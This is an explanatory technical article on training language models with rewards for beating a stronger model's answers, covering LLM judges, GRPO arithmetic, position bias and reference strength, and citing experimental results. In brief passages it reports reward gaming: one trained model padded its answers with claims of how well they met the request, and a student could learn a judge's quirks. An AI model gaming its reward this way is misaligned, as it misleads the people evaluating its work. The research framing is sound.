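# Rewarding a model for beating a stronger model's answers: how the comparison works, what it can teach and how it fails

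## What is a reward based on beating a stronger model's answer?

One way to train a language model is to compare its answers with those of a more capable model and reward it when its answer is judged better. Suppose the prompt asks for a letter to a landlord about an unreturned deposit. A small model writes one, and a judge, usually another language model, compares it with a letter that a stronger model has already written for the same prompt. If the judge prefers the small model's letter, the small model earns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make similar letters more likely. Training repeats this process over thousands of prompts.

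The small model is the *student*. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples, call it the *policy*. The stronger model is the *teacher*. A *rollout* is one complete answer that the student produces during training, and the *reference answer* is the text it has to beat. The *reward* is a number. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the method to teach fairly small models to write long articles. A rollout earned 1 for beating the reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Most of the reference answers came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Plus, and Qwen-Plus also judged the comparisons.

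The opponent can also be another of the student's own answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a scheme in which the judge compares the student's rollouts with one another, sometimes using one randomly chosen rollout as the common opponent. This ranks the student's attempts but, unlike comparison with a teacher's answer, doesn't measure them against an outside standard.

### Why these tasks need a judge

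For some tasks, the reward can come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. These "verifiable" rewards have worked very well for reasoning. But a program can't check a letter to a landlord this way, because many different letters could be good and readers disagree about which is best. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on the verdicts of a reward model or a judge as still the main approach for such tasks. For example, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a judge specifically to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with checkable answers.

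In pointwise judging, a judge scores a single answer, say from 1 to 10, while in pairwise judging it reads two answers and picks the better one. Lei and colleagues chose pairwise judging because they considered pointwise scores noisy and poor at separating answers of similar quality.

In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with pointwise scores and, separately, with a reward for beating GPT-4o's answer, using the same judge and the same 7,500 prompts. Pointwise scores raised the model's average benchmark result from 24.3 to 35.8, and the pairwise reward raised it to 39.9. The pointwise version did slightly better on creative writing and on one of the chat benchmarks. The pairwise reward's overall advantage could have come from making the judge choose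 between answers or from showing it a strong answer while it chose, because the experiment changed both at once.

### Learning from preferences

Learning from comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without writing down a formula for good behaviour. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. In some domains, people found this easier than giving an absolute score. They could also recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or specify one, and about an hour of their feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

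Reinforcement learning needs far more rewards than people can supply by hand, so Christiano and colleagues trained a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the human choices. To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

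$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

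The assumption that each answer has a single score cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and real preferences are sometimes circular in this way. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason to train on comparisons directly. When a judge compares a rollout with a reference answer, the assumption isn't needed, because the verdict can be used directly as the reward.

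Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for answer *y* to prompt *x*, and the fraction is the probability that the student now gives this answer divided by the probability that it gave it before reinforcement learning began. If training has made the answer much more likely, the logarithm is large and more is subtracted from the reward. The constant β controls how much. The subtracted term is called the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Stiennon and colleagues used it to discourage the student from settling on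 a single style of answer and to keep its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since scores for unfamiliar text may mean very little. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main runs because it had not improved results.

### From human feedback to win rates

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers next had models supply them. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to label harmlessness. The model read two answers to a harmful request and picked the better one according to a short list of written principles. A reward model then learned from both kinds of label. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

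Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested whether training on AI feedback could match training on human feedback. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they split evenly. Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and having an off-the-shelf language model score each rollout during training. This worked at least as well, and current systems that put a judge directly into the training loop use the same approach.

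The fixed opponent began as a way to measure progress. Stiennon and colleagues had already reported how often people preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author wrote. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) automated that kind of test for general instructions. It used language models to imitate human annotators and compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with answers by Davinci003, an OpenAI model. A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins. AlpacaFarm used the fixed opponent only in the test; during training, the simulated annotators compared pairs of answers from the student's own starting model.

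AlpacaEval, the public benchmark that grew out of this work, kept the 805 instructions. Its second version replaced the old OpenAI opponent with GPT-4 Turbo, as *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) notes. It also used GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the judge gives a probability, for each instruction, that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that is compared with itself scores exactly 50%. They added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long.

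Turning such a benchmark into a reward only requires running the comparison during training and rewarding the student for winning. Suitable judges were already in use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recounts that they first supplied cheap preference labels and later served for evaluation and then for new kinds of reward. Earlier work also often subtracted the score of a reference answer from the score of the rollout to steady the training, as Mahan, Phung and colleagues point out in *Generative Reward Models* (2024). Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference equals the log-odds of the rollout beating the reference answer. A rollout with an even chance gets 0, and one with a 75% chance gets the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. In a sense, those systems already rewarded the student for beating a reference answer, although the reference was written by a human or by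 the starting model. By 2026 the version with a teacher was familiar enough for Huang and colleagues to use it as a baseline for a newer method. They trained the baseline with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several rollouts per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### How it differs from copying the teacher

*Supervised fine-tuning* on a teacher's answers trains the student to copy them. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each successive word of the teacher's letter, given the prompt and the preceding words. The student never writes a letter during training, and the training doesn't distinguish features that made the teacher's letter good, such as a well-chosen argument, from incidental ones, such as a spelling quirk.

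In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) the student chose. In the most common form, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) sets out, the reward for a token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is about +0.7. If the student gave it 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is about −1.4. This feedback is much more detailed than a single verdict on a whole letter, because it shows where in the text the student went wrong. However, it requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold, whereas a comparison needs only the teacher's finished text.

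The larger difference is in what each method trains the student to do. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce the teacher's text. On-policy distillation, as *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) explains, trains it to act as the teacher would at each point that its own writing reaches. This method penalizes even a better sentence than the teacher would have written if the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does. A reward for winning depends on which answer the judge prefers, so the student can get the full reward for a letter that looks nothing like the teacher's.

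Rosset and colleagues compared training a model to copy a stronger model's answers with training it on comparisons that included those answers. They started from a seven-billion-parameter model that won 7.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. Further fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers raised its win rate to 8.0%. Three rounds of training on comparisons instead, in which GPT-4 Turbo ranked five of the student's answers together with one of its own, raised it to 25.0%. Their method is related to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the student on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, whereas Lei and colleagues used a numerical reward. The student trained on comparisons wrote answers more than 50% longer than those of the copying student, but its win rate was still much higher after correction for length, at 22.6% against 11.6%.

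### Four jobs for a strong model

The experiment by Rosset and colleagues has another feature that matters for reading its result. A strong model can write the reference answers, judge the comparisons during training, serve as the opponent in the final test, or judge that test. These are separate jobs, and separate models could do them. In this case GPT-4 Turbo did all four. Huang and colleagues spread the work out more:

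| Job | Rosset and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the reference answer | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
| Judge during training | GPT-4 Turbo | Qwen3-235B |
| Opponent in the final test | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge of the final test | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |

The most serious overlap is probably using the same model as the judge in both training and testing. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo favored numbered lists. A student trained on its verdicts would learn to write them, and a test with the same judge would record this as an improvement, whether or not human readers liked the lists. With Qwen3-235B as the training judge and GPT-4o as the test judge, a habit that only Qwen rewards should not raise the test score. Some overlap remains, because GPT-4o also wrote the answers the student was learning to beat, and all the models involved may share preferences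 that people do not have.

One model often fills several roles because the strongest available model is the natural choice for each, and benchmarks come with a default opponent and a default judge. People can judge the answers instead, as they did for Lee and colleagues, but those researchers estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

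## How is a comparison turned into a training signal?

Before training starts, the teacher answers every prompt once and the researchers store its answers. In each training step, the student writes several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and the judge compares each rollout with the stored answer. A program converts the verdicts into rewards, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the student's parameters. Huang and colleagues used 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 512 comparisons per step.

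The eight rollouts differ because the student draws each token at random from its own probabilities. One letter to the landlord may cite the legal deadline for returning a deposit, while another leaves out the amount. The comparisons show which of these differences help a letter win.

### What the judge reads

The judge in this experiment, Qwen3-235B, received the user's question and two answers. Response A was always the student's rollout, described in the prompt as an answer "that may need improvement", and Response B was always GPT-4o's answer, described as "a high-quality reference answer". The judge had to identify what the question required, for example in completeness, factual accuracy, safety and style, and compare the answers on those points. Under its instructions, A could be the better answer if it followed the user more closely, was safer or fitted the requested style better,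 and the judge was not to favour an answer for its position or length. The judge reasoned step by step, wrote a critique of A, and then chose A or B, with no option to declare a tie.

Huang and colleagues included the critique for their own method, in which the student uses it to write improved attempts, so the critique was not allowed to mention or copy from the reference answer. The plain comparison reward needs only the verdict, which is scored 1 for A and 0 for B. Lei and colleagues also allowed ties, scored 0.5.

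Telling the judge which answer is the reference may bias it towards that answer. But the same bias applies to all eight rollouts, so it should make wins rarer without much changing which rollouts come closest to winning.

### From verdicts to an update

Suppose that one of the eight letters beats the teacher's, one ties and six lose. The rewards are 1, 0.5 and six zeros. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

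$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

The mean is 1.5/8, or 0.1875, and the standard deviation is about 0.348. The winning letter's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.1875)/0.348, or about +2.33. The tied letter gets about +0.90 and each losing letter about −0.54. The tied letter didn't beat the teacher's, but its advantage is positive because it scored above the student's average.

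Rewards of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss would give the same advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread cancels any change of scale. Moving the tie's reward closer to that of a win or a loss would change the advantages.

GRPO gives every token in a letter the same advantage (*Range-GRPO*, 2026). Training therefore makes everything in the winning letter more likely, including any clumsy sentence, and everything in the losing letters less likely, including the good sentences. A single verdict doesn't show which sentence made the difference. The effect of clumsy sentences shows up only over many groups, if they appear more often in losing letters than in winning ones.

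For each token, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the student wrote the rollout, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token in the winning letter had a probability of 0.30. Once training has raised it to 0.36, raising it further does not increase the objective. This keeps one lucky letter from changing the student too much at once. The standard version also subtracts a KL penalty, but Huang and colleagues set it to zero.

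If all eight letters lose, or all eight win, every reward equals the mean and the spread is zero. The advantages are then set to zero, and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

Dividing by the spread also affects how much each prompt counts. If only one letter in a group of eight wins, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if four win, each gets +1. Huang and colleagues left the division out, which reduces these advantages to 0.875 and 0.5 and so narrows the gap. One reason to leave it out is that when the teacher is much better than the student, a lone win may well be the judge's mistake, and the division gives it extra weight.

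### Position bias

Judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have preferred the first text half the time. Claude preferred it about 60% of the time. Judges can also favour the second answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, found that their judges chose the first answer between 32% and 68% of the time, depending on the task and on which model had written the answers. In most cases the figure was below half.

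The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. If the verdicts agree, they stand. If they disagree, researchers have handled it in several ways:

- *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes averaging the judge's scores over both orders. For simple verdicts, this amounts to a reward of 0.5.
- Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, compare rollouts with one another. They count a disagreement as a tie and leave both rollouts out of the update.
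- Guan and Du, who select the best of several finished answers and train nothing, toss a coin.
- Jia and colleagues collect several votes in some runs, and count a rollout as a winner only if it wins all of them.

The choice can reverse what the student learns. Suppose the tied letter in the example above won in one order and lost in the other. If it gets a reward of 0.5, its advantage is +0.90, so training makes similar letters more likely. If the rule requires a win in both orders, its reward is 0 and its advantage is −0.38, so training makes similar letters less likely.

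Judging everything twice doubles the cost of judging, and position bias may do less harm than its size suggests. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in a fifth of cases, and the rollout always comes first. A letter that deserves to win 30% of the time would then win 44%, and one that deserves to win 60% would win 68%. The better letter still earns more on average, and subtracting the group's mean removes the shared part of the inflation.

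*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves a similar result for comparisons between a learner's own attempts. If the order of presentation doesn't depend on what the learner did, position bias only adds noise to the updates and leaves their average unchanged. Yu tested this on a simulated moon landing, where training with error-free verdicts reached a final score of 262. Position errors that reversed about a quarter of the verdicts lowered the score to 250, while random errors at the same rate lowered it to 70.

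The argument fails if the bias is so strong that nearly every rollout wins or nearly every rollout loses, because the rewards within the group then barely differ. Judging in both orders protects against that. It also gives a middle grade to letters that win in only one order, which a single verdict would treat the same as clear wins or clear losses.

### Doing without the teacher's answer

When the student's rollouts compete with one another instead, the judge can compare every rollout with every other, use a randomly chosen one as the *pivot* that all the others face, or take the group in separate pairs, as Cao and colleagues do. The cost differs greatly. This table counts judge calls when the judge sees each pair in both orders:

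| Opponent of each rollout | Calls for *n* rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored teacher answer | 2*n* | 16 | 32 |
| One rollout chosen as pivot | 2(*n* − 1) | 14 | 30 |
| One partner | *n* | 8 | 16 |
| Every other rollout | *n*(*n* − 1) | 56 | 240 |

Using a pivot instead of a stored teacher answer saves only two judge calls, which is not a good reason to drop the teacher. The teacher also has few answers to write. Huang and colleagues went through 7,500 prompts twice, with eight rollouts per prompt each time. This takes only 7,500 reference answers, but 120,000 judge calls if each comparison is judged in one order. Comparing all pairs of rollouts in both orders would have taken 840,000 calls.

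The extra calls needed to compare all pairs do seem to improve the trained model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B served as both student and judge. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.0% after training with a pivot, and to 43.9% after training with all pairs. On the hard prompts of another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the untrained model scored 6.4, the pivot version 6.3 and the all-pairs version 8.5.

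Other methods get most of the information from all pairs with fewer judge calls. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) describes a tournament among the rollouts that took 21 calls per prompt, compared with 28 for judging every pair once. The tournament also cut training time by almost a quarter, and the trained model scored 6 points higher on long-form writing. Yu had the judge rank a whole group at once, which gives a verdict on every pair in a single call.

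A pivot's weakness is that every reward in the group depends on one random draw. If the pivot is the worst letter, every other letter wins. Jia and colleagues, who call this method Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization, therefore discard lopsided groups, which for 16 rollouts means any group where wins and losses differ by ten or more. They use rewards of +1 and −1 directly as advantages, reasoning that a randomly drawn opponent is as likely to be better than a given rollout as worse, so the rewards should average about zero.

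The student model, Writing-Zero, started as Qwen3-32B-Base, which had no fine-tuning on example answers. Its score on an in-house test of 211 writing requests rose from 1.23 to 3.84. Training the same base model with GRPO on scores from a conventional reward model raised its score to only 2.83, and some of its answers turned into gibberish. That model also padded its texts with explanations of how well they met the request, which were on average about seven times as long as Writing-Zero's explanations. The two runs differed in both the judge and the algorithm, so the gap can't be attributed to the comparison reward alone.

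Jia and colleagues compared the two training methods again, this time starting from a stronger model, and found a much smaller difference. On 166 requests, human evaluators preferred the comparison-trained student's answer 28 times and the score-trained student's 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal.

Dropping the teacher's answer makes the student's progress harder to track, however. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that win rates within a group always add up to the same total. If the judge compares every pair in a group of eight letters, it awards 28 wins whether the letters are excellent or terrible. The average reward therefore can't rise, and researchers need a separate test to see whether the student is improving. With stored teacher answers, the average reward is the student's win rate against those answers, which researchers can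 watch during training.

Yu shows that, on average, the update still moves the student towards answers that would beat a frozen copy of the current student, and that copy changes with every step.

Without a teacher's letter, the judge also has less to compare. If all eight of the student's letters leave out the legal deadline, nothing the judge reads draws attention to the omission, whereas a teacher's letter that included the deadline would. But if all eight then lose to it, the student still learns nothing from them. The teacher's letter helps once at least one of the student's letters mentions the deadline and wins or ties because of it.

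Comparing answers within the group nearly always produces some winners and some losers, however weak the student is, and the opponent improves along with the student. Jia and colleagues considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the opponent, but decided against it because the student would outgrow it and then be compared with a weak text. A student can outgrow a stored teacher answer in the same way.

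The comparisons within a group are also closer, so they are harder to judge. In a small trial, Yu used a language model as the judge while training systems on the moon-landing task. When two crashes were almost equally bad, the judge was right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Systems trained on its verdicts landed in 27% of attempts, compared with 92% for systems trained on error-free verdicts.

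### Ranking first, training later

In the offline route, the judge runs before training. The student writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge ranks them together with the teacher's, as in the experiment by Rosset and colleagues. The researchers then turn the ranking into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer and train the student on them, usually with DPO.

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

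$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each fraction measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. DPO multiplies the logarithm of this fraction by a constant, β, and treats the result as the answer's quality score in the Bradley-Terry model. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins.

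At the start, both fractions are 1, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 7.4 times as likely and the rejected one a twentieth as likely. The logarithms are about +2 and −3, so the scores differ by 0.5, the predicted chance is 62% and the loss is 0.47. The pair now also has less influence on further updates, because its weight is proportional to the predicted chance of the opposite preference, which has fallen from 50% to 38%.

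The eight letters in the earlier example would give seven pairs against the teacher, with the student's letter preferred in one and the teacher's in six. The tie gives no pair. A group of eight losses, which is useless to GRPO, gives eight pairs. The offline route can therefore learn from prompts on which the student never wins, but partly by raising the probability of text the teacher wrote, which brings it closer to copying. The training loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

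The pairs need judging only once and can be reused for several training runs. But the answers come from an earlier version of the student, so the pairs correct fewer of its current mistakes as training changes how it writes. Researchers can reduce this problem by alternating between collecting new answers and training on them.

### Do judges compare more reliably than they score?

All these methods assume that a judge is better at choosing between two answers than at giving each one a score. Yu tested this using written descriptions of simulated moon landings. The game's reward gave the true quality of each landing. Two Gemini models scored 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10 and compared them in pairs. If a judge gave two landings the same score, Yu counted that as half right.

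| Judge | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy from direct comparison | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 66.0% | 50% |

The scores were too coarse. The stronger judge gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied. Ties explain only part of the difference. On pairs with different scores, the stronger judge ranked the two correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 66% in direct comparison. Both methods were close to chance when two landings were nearly equal in quality.

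The accuracy figures look low partly because the judges didn't know one detail of the game's reward. A craft that stood still on the pad with its engines firing slightly did not get the landing bonus.

Comparison also gives steadier rewards. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), a judge repeatedly assessed the same answers to reasoning problems, and its rewards varied much less when it ranked all the answers together than when it scored them one at a time. Students trained on comparisons have also mostly done better than those trained on single scores. In *Tournament-GRPO*, the average result was 39.0 with single scores and 46.3 with all-pairs comparison. The small Qwen student that judged its own rollouts reached a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% when each rollout was scored separately, lower than with either the pivot or the all-pairs version.

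The advantage shrinks or disappears when the scoring judge has detailed criteria. Guan and Du had models choose among eight solutions to problems in mathematics, chess and other subjects. In one method, a judge simply picked the better of two solutions. In another, a judge checked each solution separately for specific qualities, such as logical soundness, and the solution was scored by its number of approvals. With five judgments per decision in both methods, the separate checks gave better results in nine of ten settings. But when Guan and Du used the same specific qualities in both methods, comparing solutions gave better results than checking them separately in all fifteen settings they tried.

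Huang and colleagues' results fit this. They also trained students on scores from a judge that had a list of criteria written for each prompt. The Llama student averaged 40.1 with these scores, almost the same as with the reward for beating GPT-4o's answer. A Qwen student averaged 67.1 with the criteria-based scores and 67.0 with the reward for beating GPT-4o's answer, against 63.0 with scores given without such a list. On these benchmarks, giving the judge a list of criteria helped about as much as giving it a strong answer to compare with.

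## How strong should the teacher's answer be?

A student trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if its rollouts all beat the reference answer or all lose to it. Otherwise, how much it learns depends on how often they win.

Suppose that each of eight rollouts wins with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that there are no ties. All eight win or all eight lose with probability

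$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these groups silent.

| Chance that a rollout wins | Share of groups that are silent | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 0.01 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 0.05 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 0.09 |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 |

Larger groups help, but at a price. With 16 rollouts the 66% falls to 44%, and the student has to write twice as much.

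The last column is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which shows how much a small improvement in quality raises the chance of winning. If a letter is evenly matched with the teacher's, an improvement of 0.2 points raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the teacher's letter is so much better that the chance is only 5%, the same improvement raises it to 6%, so it will rarely change the judge's verdict.

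A fixed reference moves along this curve as the student improves. If the teacher's letter starts one point ahead, the student wins 27% of the time and 8% of groups give no learning signal. Once the student has gained four points, it wins 95% of the time and 68% of groups give no signal. The reward is then *saturated*. This limit is practical, since a stronger reference would restart the learning. Whether the teacher's level limits the student in principle remains an open question.

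Groups with both wins and losses also teach the student less when they are lopsided. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates how strongly a group pushes the student towards its winning rollouts. In GRPO, the strength equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.33 for one win in eight rollouts and 0.5 for four. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Huang and colleagues left out, the strengths are 0.11 and 0.25.

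### Does a win rate near one half help in practice?

Most tests of this reasoning use mathematics problems, where a rollout is either right or wrong. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* that the distance between the starting model and the best model training could reach is at least proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). They also trained students only on problems the students solved at an intermediate rate, such as 20% to 80% of the time. These students overtook students trained with ordinary GRPO in fewer than half as many updates.

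Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a large open-weight model, provides evidence from many kinds of reward. The company's researchers assumed that a reward rises in proportion to its spread within groups, fitted one constant on a single run, and predicted how much the rewards would rise in 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79.

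Avoiding silent groups doesn't always produce a better model. Sha and colleagues estimated in advance which problems would give mixed results, which cut silent groups in the first ten training steps by 55%, but final accuracy didn't measurably change over 16 runs per method. A rate of one half isn't an exact optimum either. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses it only as a default, because errors in the reward and other features of the task can change the best rate.

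Researchers usually adjust the difficulty of mathematics tasks by choosing different problems. If they use a comparison reward, they can also keep the same prompt and change the reference answer.

### Writing-RL

Lei and colleagues built their method for long articles around this possibility. Their students were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, all previously fine-tuned on examples of good writing. For each writing instruction, they collected one answer from the student and one each from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. A grading model scored all five answers on several criteria.

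They used the gap between the student's score and the best teacher's score to estimate how much the student could learn from a prompt. They dropped prompts on which every teacher scored poorly, then kept the 1,500 prompts with the largest gaps in each of two datasets. Choosing prompts by gap alone would be risky, because a large gap means the student will almost never beat the best teacher's answer.

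The schedule deals with that problem by starting each prompt with its lowest-scoring reference, which is about as good as the student's own first answer. When a rollout beats that reference, the prompt moves to the next stronger one. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same. Easy prompts therefore advance faster than hard ones.

On 300 test pairs, the training judge, Qwen-Plus, had an agreement of 0.75 with the majority of five human annotators. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.76 and Claude 3.7 had 0.82, but Qwen-Plus was much cheaper than Claude. Lei and colleagues always showed the rollout second, because judges often favour the first answer. This avoided judging each pair twice and made it harder for the student to win, much as a slightly stronger reference would.

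Most of the runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO doesn't need groups, because a second network predicts the reward and the advantage depends on the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. The formula for silent groups therefore doesn't apply directly, but the model still learns almost nothing from losing a comparison if the second network fully predicted the result. A GRPO run averaged 84.51 over three writing benchmarks, nearly the same as the PPO run's 84.49.

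That average had been 82.17 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student before this training. The average rose from 84.04 to 87.29 for the Llama student and from 85.99 to 88.53 for the larger Qwen student.

### Fixed references of different strength

Lei and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen student without a schedule, so that each prompt kept one reference throughout. The scores are from WritingBench, one of the three benchmarks:

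| Reward | Reference answers | WritingBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | 83.71 |
| Pointwise score | None | 84.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | Student's own | 86.80 |
| Pairwise comparison | Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Pairwise comparison | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Pairwise comparison | Best available for each prompt | 82.51 |

The pairwise reward did much better than the pointwise one, although the pointwise judge also had no reference answer. Choosing prompts by the gap in scores helped less than switching to the pairwise reward. With Qwen-Plus's answers as references, the student scored 85.91 when trained on all the prompts, 86.29 when trained on only the hardest and 86.98 when trained on only those with the largest gaps.

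Surprisingly, it hardly mattered whether the student or a stronger model wrote the references, although a strong model still had to judge the comparisons. The student's own answers raised the score by 3.09 points and Qwen-Plus's by 3.27, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations of the same model. Lei and colleagues report that the reward from self-written references saturated quickly, but by then the student had made nearly all of the improvement.

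Training with the best available references left the student worse than before. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable learning when wins are very rare early on. Some of those rare wins may also have been mistakes by the judge, which would have trained the student on the wrong examples. Silent groups can't explain the drop, because they waste training without making the student worse.

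### What the schedule added

The schedules made less difference than the choice between a usable reference and one that was too strong. The average over the three benchmarks was 83.41 without a schedule, 83.83 with a static schedule that split the prompts into two sets of different difficulty, and 84.49 with the dynamic schedule. So training without a schedule produced more than half of the total gain. The dynamic schedule beat the static one by 0.66 points, while the standard deviations of the two results were 0.37 and 0.54.

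Lei and colleagues also replaced both the dynamic schedule and their way of choosing prompts with simpler versions. The Qwen student then averaged 83.11 and the Llama student 86.11, each more than a point below the full method. This result supports the combination, but because both parts changed at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the schedule.

The experiment may also have been too short to test the strongest references. About 400 steps with 32 rollouts each make 12,800 rollouts, or roughly four for each of the 3,000 prompts. A prompt needs four wins to move from the weakest of five references to the strongest, so few prompts can have used the strongest reference for long. Because a single win is enough for promotion, a student could also move past a reference by luck, even with only a 20% chance of beating it.

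The gain from the method as a whole seems more robust. When DeepSeek-V3 replaced Qwen-Plus as the judge during training, the average was 84.30, almost the same as before. The benchmarks used different judges from training, although WritingBench's grader had also ranked the references. On 100 writing instructions, human annotators preferred the trained students' texts more often than those of the strongest competitors trained only by fine-tuning. The annotators did not compare students trained on different schedules.

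Collecting the references cost about $609, more than half of it for Claude 3.7, while the judge cost about $54 per training run. References from several strong models are therefore a large expense for a small measured benefit, unless researchers reuse them for many runs.

### Other experiments

Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, varied reference strength without a teacher. They sampled several answers from the student's starting model and used the one a reward model scored highest or lowest as the reference. If the reward model ranked answers perfectly, a new answer would beat the best of *n* earlier ones with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The table gives this probability and the trained student's score on an internal test.

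| Reference | Chance of winning at the start | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 83% | 40.1 |
| One random answer | 50% | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 17% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 9% | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 2% | 41.2 |

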